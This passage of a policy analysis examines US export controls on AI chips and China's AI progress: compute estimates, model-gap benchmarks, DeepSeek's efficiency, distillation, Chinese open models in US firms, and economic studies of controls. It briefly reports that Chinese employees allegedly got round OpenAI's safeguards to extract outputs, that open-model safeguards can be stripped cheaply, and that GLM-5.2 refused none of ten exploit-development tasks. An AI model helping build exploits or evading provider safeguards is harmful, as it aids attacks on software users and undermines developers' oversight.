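The November 2026 rule on rented chips could greatly reduce the compute available to Chinese companies. If all foreign rentals had stopped at the end of 2025, that compute would have fallen by 36 percent, from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e. The actual cut will be smaller because of the rule's exemptions, any licences that BIS grants and the threshold of about 758 H100s per data centre. But Chinese companies could not retain much of the rented compute by splitting it into small lots, because they would need more than 1,350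 unconnected data centres to keep all 1,026,000 H100e under the threshold.

The rule may matter even more for future growth. Jefferies thinks Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion of revenue next year. At about $40,000 for a chip that provides 2.5 H100e, that money would buy 2.8 to 3.9 million H100e. The true amount is lower because some of the money would go to networking and other equipment, but it could still exceed all the computing power that Chinese companies were renting at the end of 2025.

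Reports from cloud companies would settle most of this if they listed each customer's ultimate parent, the chips it used and what kind of work it ran on them. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, and ChinaTalk wants the government to adopt the proposal and extend it to data centres owned by non-American companies. The new rule may bring in some of the same information, because operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must apply for a licence to continue. Those applications will not cover smaller rentals or operators that ignore the rule.

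## Whether less computing power has meant weaker Chinese AI

China can use roughly a seventh of the world's AI compute, including rented and smuggled chips. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a White House report that puts the US share at 74 percent. American developers therefore have about five times as much compute. If the compute needed for a given result falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, Chinese models should be about 14 months behind, but the best have usually been closer than that.

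### How far behind

Evaluators usually measure the gap by finding the American model that a new Chinese model matches and counting the months between their releases. On an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), borrows a method from school exams. It treats models as students and estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ together, assuming that the chance of success is

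p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found by this method that it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put it only two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some of them were private. V4 scored 97 percent on a public mathematics test, compared with 100 percent for GPT-5.5, but only 44 percent on a private programming test, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5. The private tests are probably the better guide because developers could not have trained on them.

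Most later estimates of the gap are lower. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. A Mozilla report put the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open and closed models from all countries, but several of the best open models are Chinese.

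| Estimate | Period or model's date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best Chinese and US models | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| Mozilla, Chinese open-weight models | September 2026 | 4 months |

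The gap looks much smaller when expressed as a percentage. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 percent in June. The state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October.

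A large difference in ability can produce a small gap in percentage scores, because strong models all do well on easy tasks. CAISI's figures imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time. If V4 solves it 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.6 percent of the time. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 43 points on the harder task and less than five on the easier one.

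Results also depend on the kind of work. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat the newest public American models, including one only a week old, in front-end coding on the Arena ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that in 41 tests of turning a software flaw into an attack, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

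The gap in cybersecurity then narrowed quickly. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that by September an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was five months old. The committee's chairman and his co-author concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in such areas. A five-month lag is only slightly shorter, but this time Anthropic had thought the capability too dangerous to release.

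A lag of four to eight months therefore seems a fair estimate for models released in 2026. The lag matters more when progress is fast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, estimates that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model eight months behind can handle tasks only a quarter as long.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

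These estimates mostly compare released models, so they miss part of the American lead when developers hold back stronger ones. The lead in what developers actually have is

true lead = measured lead + American release delay − Chinese release delay

If American developers wait three months before releasing a model and Chinese developers wait one, a measured American lead of six months is a true lead of eight months.

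Comparisons of public models can miss stronger models that developers have withheld. CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 left out Mythos Preview because Anthropic had given it only to selected partners. When CAISI did test it, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on the exploit benchmark, compared with 41 percent for the best public model in the comparison and 21 percent for GLM-5.2. A withheld model can help its developer with research and help partners repair software, but most American companies don't benefit from it until it is released.

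### DeepSeek's cheap model

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, published its V3 model in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 a month later. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) that both models relied on the H800, the chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first broad US controls. R1's quality and low price helped wipe almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in one day.

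Much of the excitement concerned a training cost of $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated this figure in its technical report on V3 by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That is about 57 days of training on the company's 2,048 H800s. The figure covered only the final training of V3, not earlier research and experiments, salaries, data or the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek later said that training R1 on top of V3 cost a further $294,000. A House committee reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips in all, according to the South Asian Herald. If so, the final training of V3 used about 3 percent of them.

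The savings in that run were nevertheless real. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word), because it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main run needed roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

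Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as many calculations, though it would probably have produced a better model. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, compressed the data the model keeps in memory about earlier text, and scheduled its calculations to partly offset the H800's slow connections.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought that chips still mattered despite gains in efficiency. In a 2024 interview with a Chinese technology outlet, he said that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, with less efficient training and less efficient use of data contributing equally to the gap.

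### Failed controls or delayed ones

Many commentators took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. Supporters answered that R1 had come too early to show whether the controls worked. DeepSeek could buy H800s legally until October 2023, and a model reflects chips that its developer acquired a year or more before. Later Chinese models should therefore have caught up with American ones if the controls had failed, and fallen further behind as American developers moved to newer chips if the effect was only delayed.

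It is unclear whether less computing power has made Chinese AI weaker. CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model when it came out in November 2025 but still trailed the leading American ones. DeepSeek V4 did not come out until 15 months after R1. The *Financial Times* had reported in 2025 that DeepSeek failed to train a new model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia's. V4's eight-month lag behind the American frontier fits a delayed effect of limited computing power, but GLM-5.2 and Zhipu's September model then came closer to that frontier.

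Chinese developers also kept getting foreign chips by buying H20s, smuggling and renting, so the shortage that was expected to widen the gap was only partial. This makes it hard to refute the idea that the effect is delayed. The November 2026 rule on rented chips should worsen the shortage, which makes it a better test. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models. Even a nine-month lag would be well within the range since 2023.

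### How developers get by with fewer chips

One would expect a seven-month lag from a compute disadvantage of about 2.2 times rather than five. This may be partly because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among several rival laboratories. Chinese developers can also reduce the harm from a shortage in three ways.

Chinese developers can find more efficient algorithms. A standard language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A text of 100,000 tokens requires about 5 billion comparisons. A DeepSeek model from September 2025 first selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens and makes the full comparison only with those, which cuts the number to about 205 million. Selecting the tokens also takes some compute, so the real saving is smaller. Brendan Burke, an analyst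 at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had reduced such calculations by an order of magnitude because they had less compute. American developers can copy methods like this once they are public.

The resulting models are cheap, though how cheap depends on which American models they are compared with. Ameya Kanitkar of the measurement company Larridin told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handled about 75 percent of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of American ones. CAISI instead compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, and across all seven its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. Much of the Chinese models' price advantage over the best American models therefore comes from their being less capable.

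Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is more controversial. It saves compute because the stronger model needs fewer attempts to find a good solution. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time needs about 100 attempts to get one correct solution to learn from, while a stronger model that solves it half the time needs about two.

American companies had complained about distillation for some time. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of extracting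 billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with Beijing's knowledge. The agencies called distillation "the core" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop, and claimed that it had let DeepSeek understate its training costs. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

The number of tokens does not show how much distillation helped. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. But developers teach a model to reason and use tools late in training, when far less data is needed and good examples help most. The agencies' evidence makes large-scale distillation likely, but it does not show how far behind these companies would be without it. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, so Chinese developers cannot distill models that American developers have kept to themselves.

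Finally, a developer can publish its model's weights and let users supply the hardware. A company in Ohio that runs Alibaba's Qwen on an American cloud uses none of China's chips, and it can legally use the newest Nvidia ones. Outside developers also improve the models. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese open models with 1,792 adapted versions of them. In every size class, the best of the adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, with the largest gains among small models. However, the original developer may earn nothing when others use or improve its model.

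### What a shortage still prevents

Open release does little for research. Published methods help laboratories with less compute catch up, but rarely help them get ahead. Before a large training run, developers test many ideas at smaller scale, and DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excluded the cost of this work. A laboratory with five times the compute can run five times as many experiments, or test promising ideas at a scale where weaknesses show up.

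Having few chips also makes it hard to serve customers. In February 2025, at the height of its fame, DeepSeek stopped letting business customers add credit to their accounts because it was short of server capacity.

Agents need even more compute. In one test by the British and American institutes, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt, enough for 200,000 chatbot answers of 500 tokens each. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable public American models completed it in six and seven. If those rates are right, K3 would need about nine attempts to match the weaker American model's chance of succeeding in one (1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61). A country with weaker models and fewer chips is thus at a double disadvantage when it wants to run millions of agents, because it needs more attempts and has less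 compute to run them. This matters less to a single hacker, since nine such attempts would cost only about $3,100 even at DeepSeek V4's highest listed price of $3.48 per million tokens.

### Did the controls make Chinese AI more open?

Jin and colleagues argue that American restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open models, which nobody can cut off. They studied how often programmers copied AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in the weeks around four American policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. Copies of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the group they associated with China, and by 0.012 in the group they associated with the United States. They also found that Chinese research on using less compute grew relative to American research after the 2022 controls.

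The GitHub result is weaker than it looks. The study inferred location from the time of day, assigning 18 of 24 hours to China. If the times are in UTC, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" group includes the European working day and the American morning. The period after the last event, on 2 December 2024, also includes the release of DeepSeek V3, which gave programmers everywhere a reason to copy Chinese projects. Beijing had also been promoting open source since at least 2015. The controls may well have made openness more attractive, but this evidence cannot separate their effect from other influences.

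The spread of Chinese models is much better documented. By the end of 2025, programmers had made more than 100,000 versions of Qwen, and seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face came from Chinese laboratories, according to longform.social's summary of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). American patents almost never mention Chinese models, which Jin and colleagues attribute partly to companies' reluctance to disclose that they use them. Delay may be a simpler explanation, since US patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months.

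### Chinese models in American companies

Two House committees published an investigation of this spread on 20 November 2026. It centres on three companies, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) details their answers. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot, and this became public only when an independent developer noticed.

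The Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare this to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. They warn that Chinese developers are selling at a loss with state support and will charge more once customers depend on them. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

The companies' answers only partly support the comparison. DoorDash thought replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, and a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer later charges for new ones. Running the models on American servers also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Hidden flaws or political bias in the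 models are a more serious concern, because a company can pass them on to its own customers without knowing.

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen recommend 12 measures, including an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026) called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

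### Controls on models that anyone can copy

The now-repealed American control on model weights never applied to published weights, which anyone can adapt and rename, as the Cursor case shows. Built-in safeguards also offer little protection. According to the House committee, removing them costs a few thousand dollars in compute. Even with its safeguards in place, GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-development tasks.

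Restrictions on *use* are more practical when the government has leverage over the user. A federal contractor that has to list the models in its products, in what the chairmen call an "AI bill of materials", risks losing its contracts if it lies. That requirement could keep Chinese models out of a power company's control room, but it would not stop a criminal or a company in Brazil from using them. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) makes a more modest proposal, that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release so that users learn about the risks early.

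Closed models are easier to protect because developers can check who their customers are and limit suspicious accounts, although Chinese companies have allegedly evaded these measures by using false accounts and intermediaries. Developers can also withhold a model altogether, but then they give up the revenue from it.

Companies chose Chinese models for their price, performance and flexibility, so an American open-weight programme might do more than a ban to reduce their use. But Chinese developers could download the American models too. The better these models were, the less the developers would need distillation.

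## What controls do to innovation and profits in China and the United States

Opponents of chip controls predict that Chinese companies will develop their own replacements for the American products they can no longer buy, and that American companies will have less money for research because they lose Chinese customers. Economists have tested both predictions, though mostly on controls that are older or broader than those on AI chips.

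### An accidental experiment in 2007

In June 2007 BIS began requiring a licence for certain industrial goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. Exporters found it hard to trace their customers' links to the army, and many avoided any sale that might expose them to penalties. BIS's draft a year earlier had covered 77 categories of goods, which it cut to 59 after public comments and a further review.

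Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used the 18 dropped categories to work out what the rule did to Chinese innovation. A simple comparison of Chinese importers before and after 2007 would have been useless, because Chinese companies were patenting more every year anyway. They therefore compared companies that had imported controlled goods before 2007 with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it subtracts the second group's change from the first group's:

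effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that average research spending rose from 10 to 18 million yuan at the affected companies and from 8 to 12 million at the others. Of the 8 million increase at the affected companies, 4 million would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the rule is the other 4 million. This estimate is correct only if both groups' spending would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, but Liu and colleagues found that research spending and patenting had moved in parallel in the two groups before 2007.

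The sample covers about 10,400 companies between 2000 and 2013. The rule cut purchases of controlled goods from the United States by 89.5 percent and from the whole world by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of what was lost. Research and development (R&D) spending rose by 49.1 percent and patent applications by 41.3 percent. Patents related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1 percent and patents on other subjects by 41.6 percent, which suggests that companies did more than imitate the missing products. Privately owned companies drove the increase.

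These percentages are approximate. They imply that total patents grew by less than either of the two groups that make up the total, which is impossible. The discrepancy comes from the mathematical transformation Liu and colleagues used to handle companies with no patents. The share of companies that applied for any patent in a given year is a simpler measure, and it rose by 2.8 percentage points. The extra innovation did not make up for the lost imports, at least by 2013, since the affected companies' sales ended up 3.4 percent lower.

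Among 1,321 Chinese companies that made controlled goods and sold to the affected importers, patents related to those goods rose by 361 percent. But that was an increase from only about 2 patents a year per 100 companies to about 9, or roughly 90 extra patents a year for the whole group. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from tax records that begin in 2014, so some of these companies may have won their customers after 2007 *because* they had innovated, although the same could be true of the suppliers in the comparison group.

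A more basic worry is that BIS did not pick the dropped categories at random. It considered how useful each product was to the military, how much of it the United States exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. Electrical machinery was the largest group of controlled goods, while the dropped goods included more optical and surgical instruments. If Chinese electronics companies were about to patent much more for unrelated reasons, the method would wrongly count that increase as an effect of the rule. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by pairing each affected company with an unaffected one of similar industry, size and research record. The increase in patents remained, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant, so the patent result is more reliable.

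### Companies on the Entity List

Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, found nearly the opposite for companies on the Entity List. They matched Chinese companies that BIS had listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a company's patent applications by 9.9 percent. The reduction was 14.0 percent when they weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it, a rough measure of quality.

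The whole decline came from companies that had worked with American inventors before BIS listed them. After listing, their patents had fewer American co-inventors. Listed companies without such partners patented more overall, apparently because more of them began applying for patents in a given year. Companies that already had the largest stocks of patents in their industry lost less.

The effects spread beyond the listed companies. Chinese patenting fell in fields that build on the listed companies' technology and rose modestly in fields that supply it. American companies that had previously worked with Chinese collaborators also patented less after BIS listed companies in their main field.

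Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, looked at finances instead. They work for MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. Of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the Entity List, 149 had published enough financial data between 2012 and 2024 to study. They also used difference-in-differences, but because BIS lists companies at different times, they compared each year's newly listed companies with similar ones that BIS listed later or not at all. Listing cut revenue by 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. It had no statistically significant effect on profit or on measures of a company's ability to pay its debts.

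Companies' revenue was down 35 percent one year after listing and 82 percent after five, although only companies listed before 2020 had five years of data. These effects are surprisingly large for a policy that restricts what a company can buy rather than what it can sell. Albertson and colleagues suggest that listed companies may have made worse products without American parts, lost customers who thought them risky, or been unable to fill orders.

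The data could bias the result in either direction. The sample includes only companies that kept publishing accounts for at least three years after listing, so it misses any that collapsed quickly, and the true damage could be worse. But a listed company may have moved its business to a new affiliate, which would look like lost revenue in these accounts. BIS allowed this for years before the short-lived Affiliates Rule of 2025.

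The companies were also fairly small, averaging about 640 employees before listing. Their sizes varied too little for the sample to include Huawei as a whole, which has roughly 200,000 employees. The 58 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how the controls affected Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Control | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
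| Liu and colleagues | Military end-use rule of 2007 | About 10,400 importers | Patents up 41%, R&D up 49%, sales down 3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Military end-use rule of 2007 | 1,998 domestic suppliers | Related patents up from about 2 to 9 per 100 companies a year |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, 2013–2019 | Listed companies and matched ones | Patents down 10%, or 14% adjusted for quality |
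| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 149 listed companies | Revenue down 58%, jobs down 33% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between the two policies. The 2007 rule blocked sales of particular goods, so an importer that could no longer buy an American component had a reason to develop one. It could still hire American consultants, work with American inventors and buy most other American products. A company on the Entity List has an even stronger reason to innovate but far less help in doing so. Cao and colleagues' finding about lost collaborators fits this explanation well.

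Albertson and colleagues cite four other papers on the Entity List that found more innovation after companies were listed, reporting higher R&D intensity, more patent filings or better innovation performance. R&D intensity is a misleading measure here because it is research spending divided by sales. If a company's sales fall by 58 percent and its research spending by 30 percent, its R&D intensity rises by two-thirds (0.70 / 0.42 ≈ 1.67) even though it is doing less research. But falling sales cannot explain an increase in patent filings, so the evidence on whether listed companies patent more or less is mixed.

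Patents are also an imperfect measure of technology. Liu and colleagues found that the number of patents the Chinese authorities later granted also rose, which makes it less likely that companies were just copying foreign inventions. But a granted patent can still describe something that nobody manages to manufacture at a reasonable cost, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patents led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

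The findings on suppliers are more consistent. Liu and colleagues found more patents among domestic makers of the controlled goods, and Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in the fields that supply listed companies. Researchers connected with the Federal Reserve, who mainly studied American companies, found that listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. A listed company can therefore shrink while its suppliers grow. If SMIC has to replace an American etching machine with a Chinese one, its factory may work less well, but the Chinese toolmaker gains a demanding customer. None of the studies estimates the net effect on Chinese industry as a whole.

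### What 2007 says about EUV machines and HBM

The incentive to replace foreign goods is at least as strong now as in 2007. In 2019 the Chinese memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain, and more than 800 full-time staff at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the project. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that no significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, so fear of future controls was enough to prompt the effort.

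Chinese companies may find it harder to act on that incentive now than importers did in 2007, especially with EUV machines. The importers of 2007 could still get some of the controlled goods from other countries, but ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Chinese companies could also get foreign help in 2007. CSIS reports that before October 2022, foreign equipment suppliers helped Chinese customers plan factories and solve production problems, and sometimes did contract research on advanced processes for them. Since then, US rules have blocked much of that help for advanced factories and for Chinese toolmakers.

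Patents can be a poor measure of what a country is able to produce. The Dutch government, under American pressure, cancelled SMIC's licence for an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in 2019. Huawei filed a patent on EUV lithography in 2022, but China's prototype machine has still not made any chips.

HBM is closer to the goods in the 2007 study, because CXMT already made ordinary memory chips when BIS restricted HBM and left Chinese AI chip designers needing a domestic supplier. CXMT moved into HBM3E, much as the suppliers Liu and colleagues studied concentrated on the restricted products. But CXMT had state backing long before the control, and it depends on foreign machines that Washington also restricts. The 2007 study is therefore better evidence that Chinese companies will try to replace HBM and EUV machines than that they will soon succeed.

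In the CSIS paper, Gregory Allen doubts any simple link between controls and Chinese progress. China came to dominate solar cells and became highly competitive in electric cars without American export controls. In chips, analysts at Bernstein Research expected China to beat its Made in China 2025 targets for design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials. Allen concludes that the difficulty of a technology predicts Chinese progress better than the presence of controls. That seems right, but Washington tends to restrict technologies that are hard to make, so one would expect slow progress in those fields whether controls helped China, hurt it or had no effect.

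### What American suppliers lost

The most thorough study of the American side is Crosignani, Han and colleagues' *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It examines how American suppliers fared when BIS added their Chinese customers to the Entity List or to two related lists, one of military users and one of companies whose use of American goods BIS could not verify. Its stock market analysis covers 156 suppliers and 250 such events between 2010 and 2022.

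For each supplier they calculated an abnormal return, which is the difference between the actual change in its share price and the change one would expect from movements in the wider market:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppliers' abnormal returns from ten days before each announcement to 20 days after it added up to an average loss of 2.5 percent, or $857 million for the typical supplier. Across the 156 suppliers, the loss totals about $130 billion. This estimate is quite uncertain. By the second day after an announcement, the average abnormal loss was 2.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.8 percent, or roughly $80 billion to $200 billion in total.

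The $130 billion reflects investors' revised expectations of future profits, added up over many separate listings, so it is not a yearly loss. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* wrongly presents it as the cost of the October 2022 chip rule. After that rule, an index of 30 large chip companies fell by 8 percent but later recovered.

The study's first version, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, reports that affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent, operating profit by 25 percent and employment by 7.1 percent, compared with similar companies that also exported to China. Banks lent them less and charged them more. But the study found no robust fall in their capital investment, which suggests that they still expected to grow.

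Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers did not make up for the lost business within three years, either at home or in allied countries. Compared with similar companies, suppliers also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and they started 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships in China. They may have feared that these customers would pass the goods on, or that BIS would list them next.

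American controls on Russia had similar side effects. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau paper from August 2026, finds that after the 2014 restrictions, affected exporters also sold less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. The share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so more companies now face these effects.

Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the Federal Reserve study, argues in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* that controls hurt the companies whose technology they are supposed to protect. He calls them "a self-inflicted wound" if Washington wants to keep leverage over China. Navin Girishankar and Matthew Borman, a former senior BIS official, reply that controls should be judged by how American companies stand relative to their rivals. In their view, a lost sale to Huawei does less harm than a Chinese competitor that reaches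 the frontier sooner and then sells its products worldwide.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Macchiavelli's figures are good evidence of the cost to American suppliers, but a fall in profits cannot show whether the controls were worth it. Girishankar and Borman's argument depends on allies joining the controls, but Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American suppliers of the listed Chinese companies gained revenue, and that suppliers in countries allied with the United States gained more.

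### ITIF's model of a complete break

The largest estimates of harm to American research come from ITIF's model of a scenario that has not happened. It estimates what American chip companies would lose in the first year if their sales to China were partly or completely cut off.

| Share of sales to China lost | Lost revenue | Lost R&D | Lost chip industry jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Entity List only) | $7.7 billion | About $1 billion | Over 8,000 |
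| 25% | $19.2 billion | About $3 billion | About 20,000 |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | About $7 billion | Over 40,000 |
| 100% | $76.7 billion | About $14 billion | Over 80,000 |

ITIF expects the complete break to eliminate almost 500,000 more jobs elsewhere in the American economy, because it assumes that each job in the chip industry supports 5.7 others.

The loss of $14 billion would be 24 percent of the industry's R&D, a percentage that follows from ITIF's assumption that companies always spend the same share of revenue on R&D. China accounted for 24 percent of American chip companies' revenue in 2024, so losing all of it would cut R&D by 24 percent. ITIF calls the assumption conservative because companies might cut R&D by more than their revenue falls. However, they might also protect R&D by cutting dividends or share buybacks instead.

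The model makes other strong assumptions. It covers every kind of chip, including those for cars and household appliances, most of which the United States does not restrict. It assumes that American companies find no replacement customers. It also assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule, so foreign competitors can take over the sales. South Korean companies gain the most ($20.6 billion), and Chinese companies gain $9.1 billion.

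That division of the gains looks unreliable. ITIF apparently assumed that American companies had the same share of the Chinese market for every type of chip. As a result, it estimates that they lose $20.1 billion of memory sales in China, mostly to South Korea. Micron, the only large American memory maker, sold only about $25 billion of chips worldwide in its 2024 financial year. The assumption exaggerates South Korea's gain but doesn't affect the total loss, which ITIF took from overall sales.

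ITIF's milder scenarios are closer to current policy. In one, a loss of 10 percent of Chinese sales would reduce R&D by only about 2.4 percent. That estimate leaves out some of the existing damage because it starts from 2024, when the broad chip controls were already two years old.

### The effect of the AI boom

Leading chip companies have increased their R&D spending. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at 30 of them and used their discussions with investors to decide which ones the controls had affected. In the two years after October 2022, the affected companies spent 68 percent more on R&D than in the two years before, while the others spent 27 percent more.

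The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the controls, because the affected companies made AI chips or the equipment for them, and demand for AI chips took off at about the same time. Even without the controls, the two groups would not have moved in parallel. Treating the comparison as a difference-in-differences study would give the absurd result that the controls raised R&D by 41 percentage points. CSIS names the AI boom as a likely explanation. It also chose companies that were in a leading stock index in September 2024, which favours those that had done well.

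CSIS's results for the 2019 listing of Huawei are more informative, because the AI boom had not yet begun. R&D grew by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected companies, while patent filings grew by 21 percent at affected companies and 12 percent at the others. With so few companies, this is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that losing Huawei as a customer reduced research.

By 2026 the boom was far larger than the losses ITIF had modelled. Nvidia's data-centre business took in more in a single quarter than the $77 billion that ITIF thought the whole American industry might lose in a year. The controls may still have cost Nvidia money, since it might have earned even more with full access to China.

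But the boom also reduces the actual cost of the controls. When factories cannot make enough chips to meet demand, a company barred from selling to a Chinese customer can sell the chips elsewhere and lose only the difference in price. The suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied did not have this excess demand. The effect of the boom is strongest for Nvidia's newest chips and HBM, and weaker for older chips that American cloud companies no longer want. If spending on AI data centres fell sharply, losing Chinese customers would hurt much more.

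### Makers of chipmaking machines

The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* cites industry research suggesting that the first two years of the broad controls were very good for business at the three largest American equipment makers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. One would expect controls to hurt these companies most, since they depend on China far more than Nvidia does, and equipment makers did warn of a "death spiral" in which lower sales would mean less research, worse products and still lower sales.

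CSIS found that the three companies' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024. China was also the faster-growing market for ASML and the leading Japanese suppliers. Sales there grew faster mainly because the controls did not cover most equipment for older chips and because Chinese factories bought machines early, expecting further restrictions. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and another Dutch supplier, ASM, said Chinese customers would probably buy less while they absorbed what they had. Some of the growth may therefore have come from sales that would otherwise have happened later. In early 2026, however, China was still the biggest customer.

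Some sales of the most advanced machines moved to other countries. ASML's finance chief told analysts in 2024 that the number of machines the company sells depends on worldwide demand for chips, not on where the factories are. If China cannot build an advanced factory, a company in Taiwan or the United States may build it and buy the same machines. Sales of equipment for older chips are less likely to move, because companies outside China are reluctant to build factories for those chips and compete with China.

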